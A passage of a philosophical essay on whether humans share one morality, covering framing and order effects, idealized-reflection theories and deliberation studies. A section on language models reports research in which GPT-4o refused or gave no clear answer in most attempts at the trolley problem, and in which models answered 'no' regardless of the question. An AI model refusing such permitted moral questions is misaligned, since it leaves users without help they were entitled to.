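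Wording also matters in the trolley problem. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that people were more willing to divert the trolley when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one, although everyone knew that diverting it would do both. In a second study, the order of the dilemmas affected the answers when all the dilemmas were of a single kind, but had no major effect in two other series. They concluded that such effects are real, but don't always appear and aren't always large.

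### Do philosophers do better?

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that order affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as those of other academics and people outside universities, even though philosophers have usually met these cases before and have practice in reasoning about them. Order also seemed to affect their principles. Of the philosophers who first judged cases where the killing was a side effect, 62% said afterwards that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who judged the cases in the other order.

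Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, ran a larger study with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was always diverting the boxcar toward one person (Switch). The other was either pushing a hiker in front of it (Push) or pulling a lever that dropped someone into its path (Drop).

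| Case | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Participants rated the second case more like the first, and their ratings of Switch shifted most. The share who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. The philosophers' verdicts shifted about as much as everyone else's, though this time the order of the cases didn't change how many philosophers accepted the principle about killing as a means.

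Participants also judged versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% of those who first saw the wording about deaths chose the risky program, compared with 32% of those who first saw the wording about people saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but framing and order affected them just as much. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems, or who said they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected. The study shows that knowing about framing effects isn't enough to avoid them, but it doesn't show that longer reflection would fail, since a minute or two of thought is not much reflection.

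Order barely changes some verdicts. In 2012 Alex Wiegmann, Yasmina Okan and Jonas Nagel asked people about five versions of the trolley problem, starting with either the most or the least acceptable one. When the most acceptable version came first, 32% said that one shouldn't divert the trolley in Switch. When the least acceptable came first, 68% did. For pushing the man in Footbridge, the figures were 76% and 80%. Only 25 people judged the cases in each order, so these figures are rough. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study found a small order effect for Push, which suggests that order does affect verdicts about pushing, but only slightly.

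### How many people change their verdict?

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, tried to estimate how often a different frame would have changed a person's verdict. In one experiment she used, a man lies to sell a faulty car. When people first read a version in which the buyer was a stranger, 88% later said that lying to a friend was worse. When they read the friend version first, 66% said so. From this difference of 22 percentage points, she calculates that 78% of people would have given the same verdict in either order. The average for all the framing and order effects she collected was 80%, which she thinks may be reliable enough for us to trust our moral intuitions until we find a reason not to.

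The same calculation gives only 50% for the disease problem. She left that problem out because participants say which program they favor, not which is morally right.

McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would switch verdicts. Suppose 60% of one group approve of an act under one wording and 40% of another group approve under a second. This could happen if 20% of people would switch, all in the same direction. It could also happen if everybody would switch, with 60% approving only under the first wording and the other 40% only under the second. Demaree-Cotton's 80% is therefore an upper limit on the share of stable verdicts.

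To find out which moral judgments survive a change of wording, researchers have to give the same people both wordings of a case, which few studies do. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the case that moral judgments are unreliable.

But some people give different answers even when the wording stays almost the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, then asked them again about a week later with only the characters' names changed. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. More than half the participants reversed at least one verdict.

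These changes don't seem to come from careful thought. When 241 participants answered a third time, those who had changed a rating before were more likely to change it again, and few said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that judgments about general moral statements were about as stable as judgments about dilemmas.

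Some of what looks like a framing effect in an individual may be ordinary inconsistency. If a person judges one wording today and another next week, and her verdict changes, it might have changed even if the wording hadn't. To measure the effect of wording on individuals, researchers need to compare how often people switch when the wording changes with how often they switch when it doesn't.

### Language models that say no

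The wording of a moral dilemma can affect language models' answers much more than people's. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing to taking action. In a second study, they found that every model they tested except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" whatever action the question was about. Such a model could answer "no" both when asked whether to act and when asked whether to refrain. People's answers stayed fairly stable when the researchers reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways, according to PsyPost. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models also tend to answer "no" whether that means agreeing or disagreeing.

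In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) gave four OpenAI models several versions of two trolley problems, 100 times each. The table shows how often the models approved of sacrificing one person when the question began "Should I" and when it began "Is it morally permissible to".

| Model | Switch, "Should I" | Switch, "permissible" | Footbridge, "Should I" | Footbridge, "permissible" |
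|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 53% |
| o3 | 86% | 97% | 5% | 9% |

GPT-4o's 14% is misleading because the model refused to answer or gave no clear answer in 69% of its attempts. Himmelreich thinks the low figure reflects safety training triggered by a request for advice, not a moral objection to diverting the trolley. The results for Footbridge are harder to interpret. An act can be permissible without being what one should do, so "Should I push him?" and "Is it permissible to push him?" can have different answers. GPT-4o-mini's jump from 7% to 92% could therefore be consistent. However, Himmelreich found other signs that it said yes to almost anything in Switch, even when he reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

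Even with the same wording, GPT-4o approved of diverting the trolley 30% of the time on March 5 and 14% on March 14, although the model's version number hadn't changed. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had altered its safety filters. If so, the change came from outside the model, and anyone comparing the model's morality with a person's would have to decide whether to include the filters in the comparison.

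OpenAI has since released much stronger models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5, with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning changed the share of answers they attributed to a particular ethical theory by at most about 5 percentage points. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether framing and order effects are larger in models than in people. It asked models which of two acts was worse and presented every pair in both orders so that a preference for the first or second option wouldn't distort the results.

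### Three ways to remove a frame

One way to remove an order effect is to ask the questions in both orders and combine the answers. Combining answers also works for different wordings, but there are at least two other methods. We could keep only the verdicts that stay the same under every wording, or show the person all the wordings and let her choose.

These methods can give different results for the same person. Suppose Ana's usual score for reporting a friend is 2 × harm − 3, and she reports if it is above zero. A question about protecting the victim adds 3 to her score, and one about betraying her friend subtracts 3. When she sees both questions side by side, she decides that she forgot something when answering the first and remembered it when answering the second, so she goes by the second.

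| Harm | "Protect the victim" | "Betray your friend" | Average of the two | Stable verdicts only | Ana sees both and chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, report | −4, keep quiet | −1, keep quiet | no verdict | keep quiet |
| 2 | 4, report | −2, keep quiet | 1, report | no verdict | keep quiet |
| 4 | 8, report | 2, report | 5, report | report | report |

All three methods give the same result for the most serious theft. For the theft with a harm of 2, Ana reports it under averaging, keeps quiet if she is allowed to choose, and has no view if only stable verdicts are kept.

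The average depends on which wordings we include. If we add a third question that also stresses betrayal and lowers her score by 3, her scores for the theft with a harm of 2 are 4, −2 and −2. The average falls from 1 to 0, so she no longer reports. We could avoid this if we had a neutral way to sample wordings, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to describe a theft.

If we keep only the verdicts that stay the same under every wording, we don't have to decide how much weight to give each wording. But the more wordings we try, the fewer verdicts are likely to survive, and a clever enough description might change almost any verdict. Two people could then count as having the same morality only because neither had any stable verdicts left.

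The third method seems the most respectful of Ana, since she decides for herself which description is misleading. But she has to read one of them first. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, people who had answered a problem with one wording then answered a similar problem with the other. Their second answers were closer to what people usually chose under the first wording. Ana might therefore side with the victim if she reads that question first and with her friend if she reads the other one first. (The order in which people hear arguments raises the same difficulty for longer reflection.)

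### Is the frame part of the morality?

The choice between these methods depends partly on what a framing effect is. Ana may have a definite morality that the wording interferes with, as static interferes with a radio signal. In that case, a frame that moves her score by 3 points can reverse her verdict only when the score is within 3 points of zero. This would explain why people's verdicts are unstable in some cases and firm in others. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, for example, 8% of participants reversed their verdict on killing someone for an organ transplant, compared with 20% for the least stable dilemma.

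There is also some evidence that framing doesn't change people's reasons. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* describes an earlier study in which framing didn't affect people's judgments about which features of a situation are morally relevant. If that is right, a person can respond to the same reasons under different framings while the wording changes how much attention she gives each one. The reasons criterion would then be less vulnerable to framing than a criterion that compares verdicts.

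Framing effects push most people in the same direction, so asking the same question repeatedly won't cancel them out. How close a case is to the borderline doesn't fully explain how much order affects judgments of it. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, the average ratings for Switch and Drop were both near the middle of the scale, yet order affected Switch about twice as much.

Alternatively, people may be responding sensibly to the wording. The psychologist David Mandel suggested in 2014 that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". On that reading, more than 200 people might be saved under the first description and more than 400 might die under the second, so it is reasonable to choose the safe program when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the risky program when they are described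 as deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on the problem would know that the numbers are meant to be exact, and that people should read the words the same way whether a problem comes first or second. Their evidence counts against Mandel's explanation of their own results, though it doesn't rule out other differences in what a wording conveys.

Order effects can look reasonable too. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may notice that diverting the trolley in Switch also kills somebody. If she wants to treat the two cases alike, her earlier verdict gives her a reason to judge Switch more harshly. But consistency doesn't determine which verdict she should revise, since she could equally conclude that pushing the man isn't so bad.

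Counting sensitivity to framing as part of the moral computation would give the unity claim some support, since people would share the tendency to shift in the same direction. But it would make the description of a situation an input, along with the situation itself. Yudkowsky's function takes only the situation, and he rejected a version in which a pill could make killing right. It would be strange to reject that version but accept one in which a choice of words could make killing right. This objection applies only to rewording that doesn't change the facts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that three kinds of added context made people more willing to break a moral rule. But added context can supply new reasons, so responding to it need not be a framing effect.

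The third possibility is that Ana has no definite verdict on some thefts until somebody asks her, and that the question helps to create one. Landy, Lemli and colleagues support this view in *Moral preference reversals* with six studies of 719 people. They found that people can reverse their judgment of which of two acts is more moral, depending on how researchers ask and on whether people evaluate the acts together or separately. Psychologists have found similar reversals among shoppers, who may prefer one product when they see two side by side but value the other more highly when they see each alone. If equally legitimate ways of asking produce opposite answers, nothing about the person seems to make one answer her real view.

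Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's results also fit this view, because people changed their verdicts without a new frame or, apparently, a new reason. But the researchers point out that the changes could be measurement error. A participant who clicks carelessly on a made-up dilemma may have stable views about real ones.

A definite computation doesn't have to give an answer in every case. A program can sort names perfectly and still have no rule for which of two people called John Smith comes first. Similarly, Ana may have firm verdicts about serious thefts and none about borderline ones. The lack of a verdict also seems the best explanation of the disease problem, in which at least half the participants would apparently choose differently under the other wording. That explanation doesn't fit the transplant case, where nearly everyone who has a verdict keeps it.

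### Do people agree more once the frames are gone?

If framing hides a shared morality, people should agree more after we remove it. Researchers have paid little attention to this question, but existing results allow a rough test. Suppose two randomly chosen people each get one of the two wordings of the disease problem at random. On Tversky and Kahneman's figures, their choices will match about 50% of the time. The rate is about 60% if both see the wording about people saved, about 66% if both see the wording about deaths, and only 38% if they see different wordings.

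Some apparent disagreement between people therefore comes from differences in the questions they answered. This could matter a great deal when comparing cultures, because translating a questionnaire means rewording every question. When everyone gets the same wording, they agree partly because the wording influences them all in the same way.

Suppose we keep only the people whose choice doesn't depend on the wording. If everyone who switches does so in the usual direction, 22% of people would always choose the safe program, 28% would always choose the risky one, and 50% would switch. Two random people with stable choices would then agree 51% of the time, hardly more than the 50% before we excluded the people who switch. The figures for philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study are similar, 52% compared with 51%.

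Removing ordinary inconsistency wouldn't reduce the disagreement about Footbridge much either. About 10% of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants reversed their verdict on that case within a week. If these reversals were independent slips, each answer would differ from the person's settled view about 5% of the time. So if everyone had the same settled view, about 5% would give the opposite answer. In the 42-country study, 51% would push the man and 49% would not, a split far too even for such slips to explain.

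Averaging over frames could increase agreement when people share a view but have seen different wordings. Keeping only stable verdicts could increase it when most of those verdicts fall on one side. We could also raise agreement across a whole questionnaire by dropping every case where the wording makes a large difference, which would remove cases like Switch but keep cases like the transplant. People would then appear to share more of their morality, but mainly because we had stopped asking about the cases that divide them.

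## Would fully informed people agree about morality?

Under the convergence criterion, two agents run the same moral computation if their moral judgments would agree after idealization, whatever they judge now. Idealization means giving them full information, sound reasoning and time to reflect. Removing framing and order effects does little to make people agree, but it corrects much less than idealization would, because those effects are only a small part of what can go wrong in a moral judgment.

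Ana and Ben might meet this criterion even though they disagree about many thefts. Suppose Ben spends a day with the victims of a theft, and his weight on harm rises from 1 to 1.5. Ana spends a day with a man whose best friend reported him, and her weight on loyalty also rises from 1 to 1.5. The table shows how much harm a friend's theft must do before each of them reports it, if the loyalty owed is 3.

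| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | more than 1.5 | more than 2.25 |
| Ben | more than 6 | more than 4 |

They now agree about a theft with a harm of 5, which used to divide them, but still disagree about one with a harm of 3. More such days might bring the two figures together, or might stop having any effect, since Ben could know exactly how a victim feels and still put his friends first.

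### Observers, therapy and advice

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with disapproval. This observer knows every nonmoral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once, including how everyone involved feels. She has no personal stake, no special feelings for particular people and no inconsistent views, but is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out moral facts because the definition would be circular if she already had to know what was wrong.

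The definition refers to "any" ideal observer, so it works only if all such observers react alike. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that they might not. Normal people differ in temperament and upbringing, and nothing on Firth's list removes those differences.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind when they could affect what she wants. A woman who fears all dogs because one bit her as a child might lose the fear this way. The therapy uses only facts and logic and does not prescribe values, so two people who start with different desires could both complete it and still want different things.

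Peter Railton imagined each person having an adviser, a fully informed version of themselves. In a 1986 example, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, which reminds him of home. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so that is what is good for him. Different people's advisers need not agree, and Railton based moral rightness on what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally, not on agreement among advisers.

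In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that people have reasons to act only if all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires about what to do. As Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, a fully rational agent in Smith's sense has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. She isn't depressed or apathetic, and she tries to make her desires fit together. Smith did not require her to reach any particular conclusion. Such a requirement would have guaranteed agreement by definition.

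### What would everyone have to want?

Two people can want the same thing in two senses. If you and I both want you to have the larger slice of cake, we want the same outcome. If we each want the larger slice for ourselves, we want the same kind of thing but will quarrel over the cake. Smith meant that fully rational agents would want the same kinds of things for themselves in the same circumstances.

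Smith treated tastes as part of a person's circumstances to explain how fully informed people could agree even though no amount of information will make everyone prefer beer to wine. For example, a beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to visit a good wine bar.

Sobel replies that this works for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he takes from Allan Gibbard. Gibbard's dislike of spinach was a taste, since he was willing to eat it if he came to like it. He also wanted not to be cruel even if he came to enjoy cruelty, which made his opposition to it an ideal. For Smith's agents to agree fully, they would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and share all their ideals, including personal ones such as wanting to dress fashionably even if one stopped caring about clothes.

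Ana and Ben seem to treat their weights as ideals. If loyalty were a matter of taste, Ana could say that she would also keep quiet if she cared about her friends as much as Ben does, and they would have nothing left to argue about. She is more likely to say that he should report the theft anyway.

Agreement can also be too general to matter. Perhaps all rational beings want to avoid mistakes, but we can't infer from that whether they would report a friend. Sobel worries that someone who defends convergence without saying how specific it must be could answer any disagreement by describing the shared desire more vaguely.

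### Every rational being, or every human?

Smith's thesis covers every possible rational agent, including aliens and machines, for a reason he gives in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). If everyone alive wanted only to maximize the pleasure in the world, they would all agree, but only because people happened to turn out that way. In another possible world, everyone might agree on something else. Morality would then depend on who existed, which is the relativism Smith wanted to avoid. Sobel likewise says that we can't make ourselves right by killing dissenters.

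Yudkowsky avoids that result differently. He thinks "right" already names a particular computation, so killing everyone who runs another one wouldn't change what is right. A perfectly informed paperclip maximizer would go on making paperclips, and he sees no error in its reasoning. The maximizer is a counterexample to Smith's thesis but not to the unity claim, which concerns only humans. Yudkowsky's evidence for that claim, a shared evolutionary history, also covers only humans. Killing the people who differed could make the unity claim true, though, because it describes a population.

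In the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Richard Chappell took a position close to Smith's. He thought the concept of morality involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents. He added that some people are incurably unreasonable, so Bob could be wrong about abortion even if no fact or argument would change his mind. On this view, continued disagreement among well-informed humans would prove little, because some of them might still be reasoning badly.

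Whether fully informed humans would agree about morality can be studied without settling whether moral realism is true, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that a realist and an anti-realist could agree that all humans would reach the same ideals after a certain kind of reflection, and disagree only about whether those ideals were the real truth.

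### Checking for agreement

Yudkowsky had already proposed a use for convergence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a very powerful AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, could think faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes only where they agreed.

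Under the proposal, the AI would check whether people agree. Yudkowsky calls it "spread" when nobody can predict what a person would want, and "muddle" when her wishes contradict one another. There is "coherence" when many people with little spread or muddle strongly agree and others don't strongly object. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific future. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

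Yudkowsky did not assume that the check would succeed. He thought it unlikely that one chain of moral reasoning would persuade every human who heard it with an open mind. He also worried that only 20% of people might care about kindness after extrapolation, and that the other 80% might form their own coherent group and vote to exclude them. He called this "a real possibility" under his proposal. These views commit him to much less moral unity among humans than his 2008 posts sometimes suggest.

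The phrase "grown up farther together" allows people to influence one another during the extrapolation, so the proposal is a doubtful test of whether they share a morality now. If Ana and Ben would agree only because each wore the other down, their agreement would be weak evidence that they started with the same computation.

People can also agree on a plan without agreeing about what is right. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think humanity is most likely to achieve a nearly ideal future if some people converge on the right values and then trade or compromise with the rest. Ana and Ben could similarly compromise on a reporting rule for their company. They would agree on the rule, but their moral computations would still differ.

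### The psychopath's pill

Yudkowsky applies convergence to psychopaths in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. He writes that even a psychopath shares our moral frame of reference if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him stop being one. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if told that brain damage had impaired his ability to care about others. Some psychopaths might refuse the pill even if fully informed, and he leaves open whether those psychopaths share our frame.

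Under this test, a person who cares about nobody can still share our morality, as long as he would choose to start caring. But a psychopath might take the pill because it would keep him out of prison or help him make friends. That would show only that he shares our dislike of prison and loneliness. His choice would be evidence of a shared morality only if it depended on the good it would do for other people. But then he would already care about others to some extent, and the example requires someone who doesn't.

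Readers noticed that a pill could also turn ordinary people into psychopaths. One asked whether ordinary people who would choose to become psychopaths belong in the same frame as psychopaths who would choose to stay that way. Another guessed that many people would take such a pill if it had few social consequences. If so, the test would remove some ordinary people from the shared frame while admitting some psychopaths. A third reader, arguing that people can differ deeply without any of them being defective, asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay man that, if fully informed, he would take a pill to change his orientation.

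### Reason and the record of moral argument

Perhaps people who reasoned well enough about ethics would come to agree, much as mathematicians who start with different hunches usually end up accepting the same proofs.

But mathematicians agree because they start from the same axioms. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Valence & Normativity* (2023) that people have no such shared starting point in ethics. He thinks moral reasoning ultimately gets its force from innate drives, such as compassion, the desire for revenge and the wish to be admired. Nearly everybody has these drives, but their strength varies widely. They often conflict on moral questions, so he expects reflection to lead people throughout the population, not only psychopaths, to importantly different conclusions. Carlsmith has similar doubts. Byrnes has no direct evidence about where reflection would lead, but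 his account explains how two people could reason faultlessly and still disagree, as Ben would if he learned every fact and kept his weights.

Smith's main evidence for convergence was historical. In 1994 he argued that moral arguments tend to produce agreement and that disputes which once seemed hopeless are now settled. He thought the best explanation was that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious.

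Sobel thinks much of this agreement came about for the wrong reasons. The arguments often contained errors, people in a poor position to object had to accept them, and the arguments succeeded among people who already shared a culture and moral vocabulary. For example, arguments against American slavery persuaded many people, but it took a war to end slavery in the South, and later generations grew up under the new laws. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* likewise examines explanations of moral agreement that don't appeal to objective moral facts.

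To support Smith, the record would have to include cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of good arguments and accurate information, and show that such cases are typical. Jackson and Medvedev found that national values have drifted apart since 1981, which suggests that contact between cultures isn't enough to produce agreement, although those decades were not a test of careful reasoning.

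### Parfit's mountain

As Sobel notes, Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it was too early to predict whether people would come to agree about ethics as they do about mathematics. He thought belief in God had prevented moral reasoning from developing freely, and nonreligious ethics was still very young. Smith largely accepted this view, but Sobel replies that it undermines Smith's own historical argument, because much past moral agreement rested on religion.

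In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit made the stronger claim that people would have similar moral beliefs if they all knew the relevant nonmoral facts, used the same moral concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. Unlike Smith, he did not think that agreement makes moral claims true. But he thought that deep disagreement under these conditions would be a reason to doubt that people can recognize moral truths.

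Disagreement among moral philosophers was therefore a serious problem for Parfit. *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, a review of the book, describes him as very conscious of it. He tried to show that the best versions of three rival traditions, Kantianism, contractualism and consequentialism, support the same principles. He compared their followers to people climbing different sides of the same mountain.

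Even if he succeeded, he would have shown only that three theories can agree after much revision, not that people would. If two well-informed people still disagreed, a defender of his claim could say that they didn't meet his conditions, because one of them used a different concept or was affected by a distorting influence that nobody had noticed. The claim is testable only if we can identify such problems without relying on the disagreement itself.

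### Eccentrics who make no mistakes

Parfit also invented a man who has become a standard test for theories of this kind. He cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants only to make other people suffer and whose desires are perfectly consistent.

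Parfit thought that the man's indifference to Tuesdays was plainly irrational. Sharon Street disagreed in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics" because they have made no mistake of fact or logic, and she argues that what they have reason to do depends on their own values, however horrible we find them. We would still have every reason to stop Caligula. She thinks these characters seem mistaken partly because we picture people like us with one odd preference, whereas a being who was like this all the way through would be very strange.

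It is hard to describe someone who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. If the man's preferences change at midnight, he will wake up on Tuesday horrified by the operation he has scheduled. Street points out that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), rejects both readings that Street distinguishes and proposes a third. Caligula is a clearer counterexample because he can want the same thing every day.

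We could exclude both characters by saying that caring about one's own future pain, or about other people's, is part of being rational. The remaining agents would agree more, but we would have put those values into the definition of rationality, which Smith had tried to avoid.

Smith now accepts that his original argument failed. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises carefully and finds grounds for rejecting them, and one ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. Smith could not say which of them had reasoned from bad premises without knowing what ideal reasoners would conclude, which was what he was trying to establish.

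Smith has replaced the argument with a narrower one. He says that an ideal agent reliably does what she has most reason to do, which other agents can prevent by interfering or by leaving her without the necessary abilities. She is most secure when everyone wants to help others have these abilities and wants not to interfere with their use. Smith concludes that these two desires are part of being an ideal agent, so all ideal agents share them. He no longer requires ideal agents to agree about anything else, which answers Sobel's complaint that on the old view nobody would have a reason to choose their favorite ice cream.

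Caligula would probably not be convinced. He can agree that he would be safer if everybody else wanted not to interfere, and still ask why that makes it irrational for *him* to interfere with them. Smith also admits that his argument leaves the weights of the two desires extremely vague, and suggests that people may have to settle them by agreeing on social rules. So even if Smith is right, Ana and Ben could both be ideal agents who share the two desires but weigh them differently, and so disagree about when to report a friend.

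### What happens when people talk it over

Hypothetical eccentrics are a problem for Smith's original thesis, but the unity claim is about real people. Researchers can't make people fully informed, but they can give them better information and time to discuss it, then see whether their views move closer together.

In 2019 James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend. The participants read balanced briefing material, questioned experts and discussed immigration, health care and other issues in moderated small groups. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most. The share of Republicans who thought undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. A comparison group of voters who did not attend changed much less.

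These are large changes for one weekend, but the participants were judging policies, so they may have revised their beliefs about what immigrants do rather than their values. Spending several days being polite to each other may also have brought their views closer. And disagreement can shrink at first without disappearing. When Ahlstrom-Vij simulated a fully informed British public, it was still almost evenly divided over leaving the European Union.

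Joaquin Navajas and colleagues studied moral questions more directly in 2019. They asked 3,288 people at one live event and 582 at another to rate how acceptable controversial acts were. The participants then formed groups of three, discussed the acts and tried to agree on a rating. The groups that succeeded often included someone who confidently held a moderate opinion and others who held extreme opinions less confidently. Navajas and colleagues think the confident moderates acted as mediators. If so, some of the agreement was a compromise on a number, and the members may not have discovered that they valued the same things.

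Discussion can also drive groups apart. In an experiment that Cass Sunstein and colleagues published in 2007, 63 people in Colorado discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. People from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and people from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. People agreed more with their own group after the discussions, but the gap between the two cities grew.

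Professional philosophers have had much longer to consider the arguments. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 of them in 2020. The figures below include respondents who only leaned toward an answer and exclude those who gave some other response.

| Question | More common answer | Less common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester | permissible, 82% | impermissible, 13% |
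| Capital punishment | impermissible, 75% | permissible, 18% |
| Switch | divert the trolley, 63% | don't divert it, 13% |
| Footbridge | don't push the man, 56% | push him, 22% |
| Eating meat | permissible, 48% | impermissible, about 45% |

They agreed much less about moral theory: 37% favored virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32% deontology (which starts from duties) and 31% consequentialism. People who disagree about theory can evidently agree about many cases, as Parfit would expect. But most of the philosophers worked at universities in North America, Europe or Australasia, where liberal opinions are common, so their agreement about abortion may result as much from shared politics as from argument.

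Eating meat is a harder case for the convergence thesis. Philosophers have debated it intensively since the 1970s, and the main facts about farming and animal pain are easy to find. Some who eat meat may not have looked into those facts, or may be defending a habit. But if neither explains most of the 48%, then people with long training in moral argument can know much the same facts and still weigh an animal's suffering differently.

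## Does idealized reflection lead each person to a single result?

Asking whether Ana and Ben would agree after idealization assumes that each would end up with one set of views. If Ana's final views depended on which book she happened to read first, we would need to know which version of her to compare with Ben. Her reflection would then be path dependent, meaning that its end point varies with the order or manner in which she receives information and arguments. Laboratory order effects are a mild form of path dependence, since they affect quick answers to invented cases. In idealized reflection, the effect could be permanent, even for someone who eventually heard everything.

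### Two arguments in two orders

Suppose another colleague, Gia, starts by giving harm and loyalty a weight of 1 each. One argument is that people overlook victims because the victims are strangers, and it raises her weight on harm to 2. Another is that a friendship is worth little if either friend would turn the other in whenever a calculation favored it, and it raises her weight on loyalty to 2. But each argument works only if she doesn't already give the other consideration more weight. The argument about friendship sounds like an excuse for a cover-up once she puts victims first, and the argument about victims sounds cold once she puts friends first.

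| Order | Weights after the first argument | Weights after both | Theft with a harm of 5 and a loyalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims, then friends | harm 2, loyalty 1 | harm 2, loyalty 1 | 2 × 5 − 3 = 7, report |
| Friends, then victims | harm 1, loyalty 2 | harm 1, loyalty 2 | 5 − 2 × 3 = −1, keep quiet |

Gia hears the same two arguments in either order and makes no mistake of fact or logic. Both end points are stable, because hearing the arguments again changes nothing. The first order gives her Ana's weights and the second gives her Ben's. Under the convergence criterion, whether she shares a morality with Ana therefore depends on the order, and the criterion doesn't even establish that she shares one with herself. Suppose Hal starts with the same weights as Gia and responds to arguments exactly as she does. They will agree about every theft if they hear the two arguments in the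 same order, but otherwise they will disagree whenever the loyalty owed is 3 and the harm is between 1.5 and 6.

Presenting both arguments at once doesn't solve the problem. Both of Gia's weights would rise to 2, which is a third stable position. She would then report a friend if the harm was above 3.

Computer scientists call a set of rules confluent if the order in which you apply them never affects the final result. In arithmetic, for example, (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) is 25 whichever bracket you work out first. In 1942 the mathematician Max Newman proved that a set of rules is confluent if the process always stops and if, whenever two different steps are possible, further steps can bring the two results back together.

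A defender of convergence therefore wouldn't need to try every order of the arguments, and ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders. It would be enough to show that reflection always ends, and that whichever argument a person hears next, she could still reach the view she would have reached by hearing a different one. Gia fails the second condition, and nobody knows how often real people do.

### Bob stops listening

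In response to Chappell's question about Bob and Sally, one reader suggested that if Bob were miscalculating, someone could show him his mistake and he would then calculate correctly. Chappell replied that there might be several ways to correct Bob, each leading him to a different conclusion that no later argument could change. In that case, he thought, no fact would determine which conclusion was the true output of Bob's morality. He suspected that this was very common, and that there might always be some sequence of information that would radically change a person's moral judgments. He offered no evidence of how common it is, but the objection works even if it applies only to some people and some questions.

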